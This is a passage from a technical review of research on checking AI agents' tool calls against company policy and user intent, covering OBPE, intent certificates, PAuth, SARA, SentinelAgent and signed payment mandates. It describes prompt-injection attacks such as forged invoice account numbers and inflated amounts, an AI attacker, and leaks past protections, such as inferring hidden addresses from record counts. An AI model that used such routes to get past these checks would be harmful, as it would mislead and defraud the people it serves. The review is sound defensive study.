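Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on mock copies of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. They ran 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, 3,621 trials in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

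The main comparison tested agents with and without OBPE, using the same prompt, which included six rules for handling data. A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

| Outcome, all four models | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
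| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The raw rates give more weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. When Millstone and colleagues counted each group of related tasks equally, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). That is still a large effect, and no group had fewer trace failures without OBPE.

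Prompt rules alone mainly changed agents' final answers. Exact disclosures in those answers fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%.

The fall in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy was supposed to refuse or hold, so an agent that obeyed the policy could fulfil at most 83% of the tasks. On the 54 tasks where the boundary altered the request or response, agents fulfilled 71.7%. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, far too few to estimate how often OBPE would wrongly block ordinary work.

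A completion counted as safe and useful if the agent did the permitted work without a trace failure or any other disclosure of protected facts. Two language models graded the answers. Weighted by task group, the rate of safe and useful completions rose by 21.8 points under one model's grades and by 19.1 under the other's. These figures are less certain than those for trace failures, which come from recorded events, because in about one in eight trials the two models disagreed on whether the agent had fulfilled the task.

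In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Millstone and colleagues added the protections in stages. Controls on which calls and records the agent could access prevented trace failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole fields and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%. Much of the benefit therefore came from editing what the agent received, which a check that only allows or refuses calls cannot do.

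They also had Claude Opus 4.7 act as an attacker on 20 tasks, changing its approach after each reply. It caused trace failures in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules only, and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. However, the attacker knew nothing about the policy, and an insider or a patient outsider might know more.

Some information still leaked. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent worked out an exact email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the boundary hid email addresses but let the agent search by them. The agent asked how many records contained certain text and learned parts of the hidden addresses from the counts.

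The results are good evidence that well-chosen rules can be enforced reliably, at least in this setting. They do not show how well a company would choose its own rules, because the same team assembled the tasks and the policies and knew which data needed protection. The evaluation also left out live services, running totals and the release of held calls after approval. None of the policies compared an action with what a user had asked for.

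### Free text, commands and code

A rule can check the recipient of an email as easily as the payee of a transfer, but the body of the email is ordinary prose. Software can search it for known patterns, as Cao and Arango Gutierrez do in an example policy. One pattern matches the fixed format of an AWS access key. Another removes any unbroken run of 40 or more letters, digits, hyphens and underscores from a tool's response, on the assumption that it is a secret token. That would also remove a full Git commit identifier, which is harmless but 40 characters long, and would miss a 12-character password. Neither pattern would match a sentence describing a confidential merger.

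Commands are harder still to check, because a tool that runs them often takes a single text argument, which may contain an entire program. A rule could detect the usual command for deleting files, but a short Python script can delete the same files without using that command. The example policy blocks the command tool completely, which is safe, but a coding assistant that cannot run anything would be of limited use.

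A company can instead offer narrower tools, such as one that only runs a project's tests. A rule can then check which project the agent names. The rule still cannot determine what the tests will do, and the agent may have written them itself.

### Rules that misdescribe the tool

A policy is only as accurate as the description of the tool it relies on. If a connector leaves out a field, no rule can restrict that field. If a service changes the meaning of an argument and nobody updates the connector, the old rule keeps running and gives wrong results.

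The OBPE evaluation had a similar problem. In 116 trials of the main comparison, a mock service mishandled the combined query, and in 65 of them it searched more broadly than the policy intended. Excluding these trials barely changed the overall result, but the fault violated one of the proof's conditions.

Many tools also lack the descriptions that such a system needs. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools specified the structure of their output. For the rest, a company would have to write the descriptions and keep them up to date. Automated analysis of Cedar policies can find rules that conflict or never apply, but it can't detect when a valid rule permits more than the owner intended.

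### Harm spread over permitted calls

An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send email. Each call can satisfy every rule, yet together they can send a confidential file to a stranger. Dogwood can express a rule against contacting outsiders after reading confidential data, but whoever writes the rule must remember every way of reaching them. One way is a payment reference, which the payee can read.

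In their review of agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues identify two main unresolved gaps, one of which is limiting the combined effect of many calls. Dogwood now covers part of this gap, but only within a single session. If a company runs two agents in separate sessions and both receive the March invoice, each can pay the supplier £1,200, and neither session's log will contain the other's payment.

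## How can a user's request be turned into something a server can check?

The Cedar policy for the invoice would let the agent pay £1,450 instead of £1,200. A lower limit would not solve this, since the next invoice might really be for £1,450. The gateway needs a rule that is made from the user's request and expires when the task ends.

### Standing policy and a single request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a standing policy from a user's instruction. An administrator sets a standing policy, such as a $500 cap on an agent's payments, before any particular task exists. A user's instruction authorizes one task and should cover only what that task requires. If a user tells the agent to pay $100, the agent is not authorized to pay $499 just because that amount is under the cap.

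A service can apply both standing policy and task authorization to the same call. Standing policy blocks actions the company forbids, even if the user asked for them, and task authorization blocks actions the company allows but the user did not ask for.

Sharma and colleagues compare task authorization to buying a house through an escrow company, which handles the money and coordinates the sale. The buyer signs one contract that covers the steps taken by the inspector, the lender and the seller, so they do not each ask for permission again. Once the sale closes, the escrow company has no authority to send more of the buyer's money.

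In 2025, South and colleagues proposed that users sign a delegation token, which could include a summary of the agent's goal and its limits. A language model would translate the limits from ordinary language into structured rules, and the user would review and correct them before they took effect. Services would rely on the structured rules because people and models can disagree about what counts as "private emails". South and colleagues left open how reliable the translation would be.

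Two designs from 2026 try to make that translation work for individual requests. Signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases.

### From a message to a certificate

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a gateway that writes a short-lived record of each request and checks the agent's calls against it. This record, called an intent certificate, stays on the server, and the agent only quotes its reference number. It is not a credential like a SPIFFE certificate. The design builds on OpenPort, an earlier gateway that both authors helped develop. OpenPort checks scopes and company policy, and it normally saves changes as drafts for a person to approve.

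The gateway first selects the text that counts as the request, which must come from a message by the authenticated user. The agent may use attachments, web pages, tool results, its own earlier replies and its long-term memory to plan its work, but they cannot add anything to the certificate. In the invoice example, the gateway counts the user's sentence about paying £1,200 as the request, but not the text of the invoice.

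Software then interprets the message, using written rules, a language model or both. For the payment, a simplified certificate might look like this:

```json
{
  "requestHash": "fingerprint of the user's message",
  "subjectBinding": {
    "actorId": "the user",
    "appId": "the agent",
    "messageId": "the message"
  },
  "intentClasses": ["create"],
  "deniedIntentClasses": ["update", "delete", "export", "admin"],
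  "resourceBounds": { "payee": "the supplier", "invoice": "March" },
  "effectBounds": { "maxAmount": 1200, "currency": "GBP" },
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "maxRoutingOutcome": "confirm",
  "expiresAt": "five minutes after issue"
}
```

The fingerprint and identifiers tie the certificate to one message, so the agent cannot reuse it for another request. The classes list the kinds of action the request covers or rules out, and the bounds limit what those actions may affect and to what extent. The confidence score is the software's estimate of how accurately it interpreted the message. The routing field sets the most permissive response the gateway may give to a matching call, which here is to ask the user for confirmation. A full certificate also records which versions of the policy and tool list applied and how the software reached its interpretation.

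A certificate covers only the intent a user expressed, as software interpreted it. Zhu and Wang do not regard it as proof of what the user had in mind. There is a wider dispute over whether anyone can call intent "verified".

Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the gateway should first issue a certificate for reading. It should issue another for deletion only after the user has approved a record.

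### Narrowing what the agent may do

A certificate can only take permissions away. Zhu and Wang write this as

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

where P_session(u) is the policy for request u, P_static(a) is the standing policy for agent a, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". Even if an attacker manipulated the software that interprets messages, the agent would not gain a tool that the company had withheld.

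Before the model chooses an action, the gateway applies the certificate by removing tools from the list the model receives. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the gateway removes the tool for exporting them in bulk, even though the agent's token covers exports. A model is less likely to call a tool that isn't on its list, and if it calls one anyway, the gateway refuses the call.

The gateway checks the certificate again when a call arrives. It tests whether the tool belongs to a permitted class and whether the records, dates and quantities in the arguments fall within the bounds. Suppose the user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent submits 2350. The agent has picked the right tool, but the amount is a hundred times too large, so the call fails.

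When a call passes, the gateway can execute it immediately, ask the user to confirm it, save it as a draft, or calculate its effects first. It never immediately executes a call that is high-risk or relies on a low-confidence interpretation. If a call does not fit the certificate, the gateway refuses it or asks the user what they meant.

The design's guarantee is stronger for the company's policy than for the user's request. The agent stays within the policy as long as every call passes through the gateway and the gateway works correctly. It stays within the request only if the certificate is no broader than the request and the gateway correctly estimates what each call will do.

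### What happened in the trials

Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks without a language model. Of these, 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. They wrote the reference certificates themselves. With OpenPort alone, all 74 tasks failed, because an unjustified high-risk tool remained visible or the gateway accepted an action that did not fit the request. With the certificates, none failed, and the list of visible tools shrank by about three quarters. OpenPort had already prevented every unsafe execution, so the certificates improved what the agent could see and propose. The test shows that the gateway follows a correct certificate, but it did not test whether software can write one.

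They then ran 306 end-to-end trials in which language models wrote the certificates and chose the actions. The three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, are open-weight, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Each attempted 34 tasks three times.

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous request: unsafe action executed | 0 of 198 |
| Attack or ambiguous request: unsafe action accepted as a draft | 40 of 198 |
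| Harmless request: completed without review | 0 of 108 |
| Harmless request: draft produced for review | 36 of 108 |

The rate of unsafe drafts was 0.09 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.24 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.27 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because each stays in the system and takes up the time of a reviewer, who might be persuaded to approve it.

The system had no unsafe executions, but it also completed none of the harmless tasks, so a gateway that blocked every change would have produced the same results. The models were partly responsible for the failures on harmless tasks, because the agent sent a malformed call in 67 of the 108 trials. There was also no matching run with OpenPort alone, so we can't tell how much the certificates contributed.

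### Kinds of action are easier to record than amounts

The unsafe drafts came from two kinds of attack. In 24 cases the agent inflated a request, usually by raising an amount, and the certificate had no limit or one too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. Similarly, in a smaller experiment with 12 tasks, all six prompt-injection trials ended without any effect, but all three trials with an inflated amount produced a draft.

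A separate test helps explain this. Zhu and Wang gave each model 55 requests and compared its certificates with their own. The models identified the right class of action in 73% to 85% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B stated the right limits on records and other resources in 58% of cases, while the other two models each did so in only 18%.

An inaccurate certificate matters because the gateway compares the call with the certificate, not with the user's message. If the model records "make a payment" and omits the £1,200, a payment of £12,000 fits the certificate. The narrowing rule does not help, because the company's own policy may allow that amount, and a better check on the tool call would not help either. The design moves much of the problem from judging the agent's action to interpreting the user's sentence, which at least contains no text from strangers.

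Zhu and Wang also applied a stricter way of reading limits to the recorded trials. It would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the number of harmless drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote its rules after looking at the failures, so it might do worse on new tasks. Newer models would probably extract amounts more reliably, so the 2026 error rates are better evidence of where the design is weak than of how often it would fail today.

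### Letting each server work out the call

In PAuth, a design by Sharma and colleagues, the servers that receive the calls interpret the request. The design treats the agent as untrusted and assumes an attacker may control it completely. Each server works out for itself which call the task should produce and accepts only that call without asking the user.

In their main example, a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. The process for the Chase server has four steps:

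1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to the servers along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. The program may use only a restricted part of the Python language, with no explicit loops.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice, after a technique for finding the parts of a program that affect one value.
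4. Ordinary software converts the slice into rules and tests each incoming call against them.

Chase never runs the program. Only the translation uses a language model, and that model sees the signed task and the tool descriptions but no web pages, emails or files. The resulting slice is roughly:

```
Chase.transfer(my Chase account, my Citi account,
               Citi.getBalance(me) / 4)
```

Chase does not know the user's balance at Citi and cannot rely on the agent to report it truthfully. So when the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a signed envelope containing the value and a description of how it was obtained. If the balance is $400, the envelope contains 400 and the expression `Citi.getBalance(me)`. The agent attaches the envelope to its call to Chase.

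Chase checks Citi's signature, divides the $400 balance by 4 and compares the result with the proposed transfer. A payment of $100 to the Citi account passes, but a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, fails. If the agent changed the balance in the envelope to $4,000 to justify a larger payment, the signature would no longer match.

When a call fails the check, the server prompts the user to approve or reject that specific payment, for example a transfer of $101.

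Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that ties a token to a particular payment, would be hard to use for this task. The client would have to state the amount when it asked for authorization, but the amount depends on a balance it has not yet looked up. PAuth can authorize the calculation before anyone knows the result.

It can also check conditions across several services. In one test, a user wants to buy the cheapest item in a shop if it costs $80 or less. The bank accepts the payment only if signed records from the shop show that the cheapest item was within budget, that the agent added it to the cart, and that the payment equals the cart total, which the user never stated.

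### Tests on 100 tasks

Sharma and colleagues adapted 95 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, and added five shopping tasks. They created 634 adversarial calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. They used GPT-4.1 for most of the translation and tried GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Sonnet-4.5 on some of the tasks. The developers of all four models have since released stronger ones.

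| Wording of the tasks | Harmless tasks that passed without a prompt | Adversarial calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten where necessary | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" here means the server asked the user for approval. The tests did not measure how users responded, and a tired user might approve a bad call.

The perfect score on harmless tasks depends on the tasks having been rewritten. In 29 of the original tasks, the user had left out a value or told the agent to find it in a file or web page. For example, one asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, and the rewritten version stated that the rent should be 1200.00. Such gaps are probably at least as common in ordinary use, because people rarely write messages with a server's model in mind.

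On tasks with complete instructions, PAuth could save users a lot of effort, because they approve the task once instead of approving each tool call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Approving each call would also mean reviewing intermediate values that the user had never thought about. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model, and the operator of each participating server has to pay for a separate translation.

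### What PAuth has to trust

PAuth does not need to trust the agent, but it relies on several other things:

- The interface shows the user the same text that it signs and sends.
- The connections between the parties are secure.
- Each server's model translates the task correctly.
- Each server tells the truth about its own data, such as a bank about a balance.
- The user reviews every task carefully before submitting it.

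Sharma and colleagues also assume that the task is unambiguous. They consider ambiguity a separate problem, because an OAuth token for transfers would be too broad even if the user had asked to send Bob exactly $100. That is true, but PAuth depends much more than OAuth on the wording of the task. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent could restate the task and ask the user to confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

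They argue that translation errors would usually be harmless, because a server asks the user about any call that its rules do not cover, and a mistaken rule is very unlikely to contain an attacker's account number by chance. This is convincing for account numbers but less so for conditions. If the model left out the $80 budget, the bank could accept a $90 purchase without asking the user. Two members of the team examined the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, which is encouraging, though most tasks were short and clear.

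The servers have to solve some other problems themselves. The Citi balance might change after Citi reports it but before Chase makes the payment. An agent might also replay an approved call in another session if the server does not keep sessions separate.

### Who writes the record and who reads it

The two designs distribute the work differently:

| | Intent certificate | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The gateway, using rules, a language model or both | Each server, using its own language model |
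| Who reads it | The gateway, when it lists tools and when it checks a call | The server that wrote it, when it checks a call |
| Who needs the user's words | The gateway | Every participating server |
| A value calculated from another server's data | The gateway can compare it with a limit | The server can recalculate it from signed envelopes |
| A value that appears only in a document | The certificate cannot supply it, so the gateway needs another check or a person's decision | No value matches automatically, so the server asks the user |

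A company can add certificates at a single gateway without asking the bank to change anything, but the bank then has to rely on the company. With PAuth, the bank does not have to rely on anyone else's interpretation, but it needs its own language model, and other servers must sign the values the bank uses. Sharma and colleagues suggest that organizations could run a trusted proxy for websites that do not support PAuth, which would bring back the reliance on an intermediary.

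PAuth also exposes more of what the user wrote. In Sharma and colleagues' version, the software sends the task text to every connected server. If a user asks an agent to pay a clinic and then email their manager about sick leave, the bank and the email provider both receive the whole request. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a server cannot check a call against a task it has not received. A gateway that issues certificates can avoid sharing the text and store only a fingerprint and the limits.

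In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares in advance which actions and resources are permitted and what is prohibited, and the agent cannot change these limits later. A model doesn't have to infer them from the user's request, so it can't leave out the payment amount. But someone has to write the declaration for each task, and most users would not want to do that to pay one invoice.

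### An account number that the user never stated

The user in the invoice example stated the amount, so either design can stop the agent from paying £1,450. The account number is harder to check because it appears only in the invoice.

In one AgentDojo task, the request is even less specific. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file but gives no amount or account. The scoring code in *PEAR* (2025) marks the task as successful if the agent sends 98.70 to the biller's account. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces the bill, which contains both the amount and the account and asks for payment by bank transfer. A system that rejected every value from a file could not complete this task without help.

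The gateway writes an intent certificate from the user's message alone, so the certificate cannot contain the invoice's account number. If the certificate sets no limit on the account, a payment of £1,200 to the forged number complies with it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an attacker may change details within a permitted high-risk action, and that stopping this requires a record of where the details came from. The gateway might still hold the payment for confirmation because of the risk, but the user would then have to notice the wrong number.

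Under PAuth, the bank would ask the user to approve the account number before making the payment, because when a value comes from a file, the slice contains a placeholder that no actual value can match. The agent can avoid this prompt by adding the number to the task beforehand and highlighting it for the user to confirm. But if the agent has copied the forged number and the user signs the new text, the bank will accept only the attacker's account. Rich Authorization Requests have the same weakness.

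A signed envelope from the service that stores the invoice would not help either, because it would prove only that the file contained the number. The account has to come from a source with authority over it. In one of PAuth's test tasks, the user asks to refund 10.00 to the friend who had just sent it, without giving an account. The bank finds the incoming payment in its own signed records and allows a refund only to the sender. For an invoice, the company's supplier register could be the source of the account, if the server that holds it supported PAuth.

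*NOMOS* (2026) uses a simpler rule for AgentDojo's bill task. The rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the account has paid them before. Like a list of approved accounts, it would stop the forged invoice but also block the first payment to a new supplier the user had not named.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that applies different rules to different arguments of a tool call. Text from a web page may fill the body of an email but may not choose its recipient. PACT treats account numbers like recipients, so it would reject a number from the invoice even if the number was genuine. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini, none of them current models. But there were only 27 attacks, and one to three of them succeeded without PACT, depending on the model. The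 agents completed 38% to 46% of harmless tasks with PACT and 46% to 60% without it.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes the more flexible principle that a document may supply details for an action the user has authorized, but may not add a new action or recipient. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result can supply the file's identifier but cannot have a second copy sent to a stranger. The paper's system, SARA, builds a contract from the user's request and checks whether each argument of an action is supported by the request or by earlier authorized steps. With GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, both older models, it reduced the success rate of attacks from between 16% and 33% to at most 0.63%.

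An invoice is a hard case for this principle, because it can be read as filling in a detail or as choosing a recipient. If a value first appeared in text urging an action, SARA does not accept it just because it appears again later. This should count against the forged line if that line is an instruction to use the new account. But the genuine AgentDojo bill also contains a request to pay a particular account, so SARA might reject the genuine bill too.

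*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reaches the opposite verdict on a similar case. In one of its examples, the user asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill it describes. The payment goes ahead with the amount and account from the file because the user invited the agent to use those details and the file contains no instructions to the agent. This suits people who pay ordinary bills, but a forged line that only lists new bank details could also get through, since it contains no instructions.

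## Can intent be verified, or only estimated?

Suppose a gateway lets the agent pay the account in the forged line because the user asked it to pay that invoice. The company's log could describe the user's intent as verified even though the money goes to a stranger. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that nobody should use the word "verified" for such a check. They support this with reasoning and report no experiments.

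### Following the rules and doing what the user wanted

Bhatia and Neuman think that people confuse two questions when they check an agent's proposed action. One is whether the action would follow the rules, such as a budget. The other is whether it would do what the user wanted.

Anyone can check the answer about rules later. If a gateway predicts that a payment will stay under £1,500, the bank statement will show whether it did. Nobody can check the answer about intent this way, because what the user wanted exists only in the user's mind. Users can complain or approve afterwards, but Bhatia and Neuman consider this weak evidence, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. A user who never looks at the account number may be happy with the forged payment until the supplier asks for its money.

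They conclude that a system should report two separate results: a pass or fail for the rules, and an estimate of how well the action fits the user's intent, with its uncertainty stated. One objection is that an estimate is worthless if nobody can validate it. They reply that the uncertainty exists anyway, and that a stated confidence level at least lets the user see it. Reporting a confidence level is more honest than reporting "verified", but a score of 92% can still mislead people if nobody knows how often payments with that score turn out to be wrong.

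### Choosing a cut-off

Software eventually has to turn an estimate into a decision. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, propose dividing trust by risk:

SMR = T / R

SMR is the "safety margin ratio". T is the product of scores for the reliability of the agent's information and of its plan. R is the highest of three scores, which rate how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The system allows the action if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, blocks it if the ratio is below a lower threshold, and otherwise asks the user.

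They apply the formula to an AI phone that reportedly got users' accounts frozen in December 2025 by tapping the screen too fast while trying to buy tickets. They score the user's instruction at 1.0, the tool at 0.9, the rapid tapping at 0.2 and the risk at 0.9. The ratio is (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2, far below their cut-off of 1.2, so the system blocks the tapping. But with a risk of 0.9, even perfect scores for the instruction, tool and tapping would give a ratio of only about 1.11, so no order with that risk score could reach the cut-off.

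Bhatia and Neuman accept the general approach but note that Shi and colleagues do not explain how to set the cut-off. They would base it mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action, because that determines whether a mistake can be remedied. To calibrate the cut-off, a company would have to compare past scores with what users wanted, but it has no record of that. It can measure how often users accept the results, but this shows only what they tolerate. Bhatia and Neuman call this problem the calibration paradox.

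A low cut-off leads to wrong approvals, while a high one leads to constant requests for confirmation. Research on security warnings suggests that people learn to click through them.

Blocking an agent can harm the user even when the block is correct. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should have let the user choose between losing the deposit and giving up the private data. If an action can be undone, they want the token that permits it to include instructions for undoing it. They also suspect that easy reversal would tempt developers to lower their cut-offs, though nobody has measured this in agent systems.

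### Passing a score to another company

Suppose the company's agent asks an accounting firm's agent to pay the invoice and attaches a confidence score of 0.9. The firm can trust the number without knowing how the first agent produced it. It can try to make its own estimate, but it may not have the user's original message. Or it can ask for the evidence, which could mean receiving another company's private conversations.

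Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score is worse than no score if the firm receiving it simply trusts it. Without a score, the firm knows it has to make its own judgement, but a number looks as if somebody has already checked it. They recommend that a system refuse to act on a score it cannot assess. They also conjecture that companies may never be able to transfer this kind of trust without the underlying data.

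Some scores keep their meaning between companies. A lender can use another firm's credit score because it can later compare the scores with actual defaults. Intent scores have no equivalent record, so the difficulty of using them between companies is partly a calibration problem. A limit of £1,200 means the same at both companies and does not need calibration.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Shi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument against checking agents in advance, based on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, regardless of how their code is written. If such a property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others do not, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether the program has it.

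Their own proof uses the related halting problem. No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that a perfect checker can tell whether any agent will ever take a forbidden action.
2. Take any program and input, and build an agent that simulates the program on that input. The agent deletes the system's files if the program stops, and otherwise does nothing forbidden.
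3. Give this agent to the checker. If the checker calls the agent unsafe, the program must stop. If it calls the agent safe, the program must run forever.
4. The checker has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

The proof shows that no tool can correctly certify every possible agent in advance. It does not rule out tools that work for particular agents, or tools that sometimes return "don't know". A gateway can still control the agent in the proof without predicting whether it will ever try to delete the files, because the gateway can refuse the deletion when the call arrives.

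A single tool call is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. It has a name and a finite set of arguments, and software can always finish comparing an argument such as 1,200 with a limit. Millstone and colleagues make a similar point about two other formal results on language models, arguing that neither shows that "a bounded typed policy decision is undecidable".

Shi and colleagues argue that checks on individual calls face the same problem, because a harmless call may prepare for a harmful one. To judge the first call, a checker would have to predict everything the agent might do next. But this is necessary only if the checker must approve the whole sequence at once. A gateway can let an agent list some files and later block it from deleting them. Permitted calls can still add up to harm, but a rule can test each new call against the recorded history.

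They also apply Rice's theorem to prompt injection, arguing that no filter can always tell whether a text will make an agent depart from its intended behaviour. For a single agent with limited output, a tester could run the agent on the text and see what it does, but would still need a definition of "intended". Rice's theorem applies to well-defined properties, and Bhatia and Neuman object that intent is not well defined. Their argument does not depend on the theorem, and it is the stronger of the two.

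### Intent in SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for US government agencies in which one agent can hand part of a task to another. A central service enforces seven properties. Six are deterministic. For example, an agent cannot pass on more authority than it received, and it can use only listed operations and return only listed types of output. Patil treats the seventh, that each subtask still fits the user's original request, as probabilistic.

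The intent check first looks for suspicious words. A small language model then checks whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. If the model finds a contradiction, the service can still override that result when the description contains ordinary work terms, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious words.

The model initially detected only 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 government examples, it detected 88.3% in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from its training. In a separate test, the intent check missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks. Patil gives no separate result for the retrained model on those attacks.

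The full system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's main benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios, but the lists of permitted operations and outputs stopped all 150 without the intent check. Patil also designed the benchmark and chose attacks that these checks could catch. Patil acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted operation, returned a permitted type of output and had a harmless description. The forged invoice meets all three conditions if the agent may make payments and return receipts, and describes its task as paying the March invoice.

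Patil argues that no deterministic algorithm can classify the intent of free-text instructions without error, unless the instructions follow a formal grammar. Patil uses Rice's theorem only as an analogy and does not "claim a formal reduction". Better evidence comes from eight instructions that each have an innocent and a harmful reading. A request for a summary of denied claims, for example, could help an agency check its work or find ways to deny more claims. The original model classed all eight as neutral, and the retrained model classed six as neutral.

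These examples would be just as hard for a probabilistic check. If the same words fit both purposes, any check would need information besides the words to tell the purposes apart, such as who asked for the summary and what they later did with it.

### Signed terms and descriptive terms

Cryptography cannot supply this missing information, but it can preserve what a user agreed to. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft open standard that the company released with Google, does this for purchases by agents. It uses up to three signed layers:

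1. A credential provider signs a credential that identifies the user and the key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs the terms of the purchase.
3. If the agent is to make the purchase on its own, it signs the final payment and checkout details with a key that the user's layer names. These signatures last about five minutes.

In Immediate mode, the user reviews and signs the final details, and the agent only forwards them. In Autonomous mode, the user signs limits that remain valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent chooses what to buy. Mastercard's example is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The standard would treat the parts of such a request differently:

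| Part of the request | How the standard treats it |
|---|---|
| Total under $300 | A signed limit that software compares with the final amount |
| Tennis Warehouse | A signed limit that software compares with the actual merchant |
| A racket and some balls | The user can sign a list of permitted items |
| A preferred brand, colour or size | Information that accompanies the request, which software does not enforce |

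An agent could therefore buy a racket of the wrong size and still satisfy every enforced term. A draft at the IETF proposes another set of constraints, on the state of the environment where the agent acts.

Mastercard's documentation describes the problem as verifying that an agent's actions reflect the user's wishes. The solution it describes only provides evidence that the actions stayed within the scope the user delegated. Bhatia and Neuman consider the cryptography sound but worry that the name will lead auditors, regulators and users to believe the larger problem is solved. This seems a fair criticism of the name, but not of the design.

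AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, also separates limits from final details. An open mandate records limits such as a budget, while a closed mandate authorizes a specific amount for one finalized checkout. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes nobody can prevent prompt injection, so the design treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. Each payment mandate must refer to its own checkout, which stops a thief from using it for a different purchase. This link protects the record after the user signs it, but doesn't help if the user signed the forged account number.

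### Valid proofs from a hijacked agent

Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can both succeed even when an attacker is directing the agent. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. With attestation, the processor gives an outside party signed evidence of which code it has loaded there. A bank could use this evidence to confirm that an agent is running the approved software and model. Prompt injection changes neither the software nor the model, because the forged instruction enters as ordinary input and the processor correctly runs the approved agent on it.

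A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it has permission to make transfers without revealing its full credential. A hijacked agent still has that permission, so its proof is valid. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that steals data from a database it has permission to use. The attestation and the proof are both correct because neither covers why the agent wanted the data.

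Otsuka and colleagues also consider a technique that uses a model's internal activity to prove which model produced an output. For the forged payment, it would correctly confirm that the expected model wrote the tool call.

Whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically is an open question, and the answer depends on what the proof has to state. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can cover any condition that a program can check. For example, an agent could prove that an account number appears in a supplier register without revealing the rest of the register. Attestation could show that a particular checking program had run. But cryptography does not turn "what the user wanted" into a condition that a program can check, so somebody has to define that condition.

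### Checking against the expressed request

Zhu and Wang define intent in their certificates as expressed intent, which gives them a condition that can be checked. They distinguish it from inferred intent, the software's interpretation, and from authorized intent, the part of that interpretation that company policy allows.

They also state formally what it means for a certificate to be no broader than the request. Let G(u) be a correct description of what request u permits, written independently of the software. The certificate C must be at least as strict as G(u) in every respect. For the amount, this means:

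C permits the amount ⇒ G(u) permits the amount

If the user asked to pay £1,200, a certificate with a limit of £1,200 or £1,000 meets this condition, but one with no limit does not.

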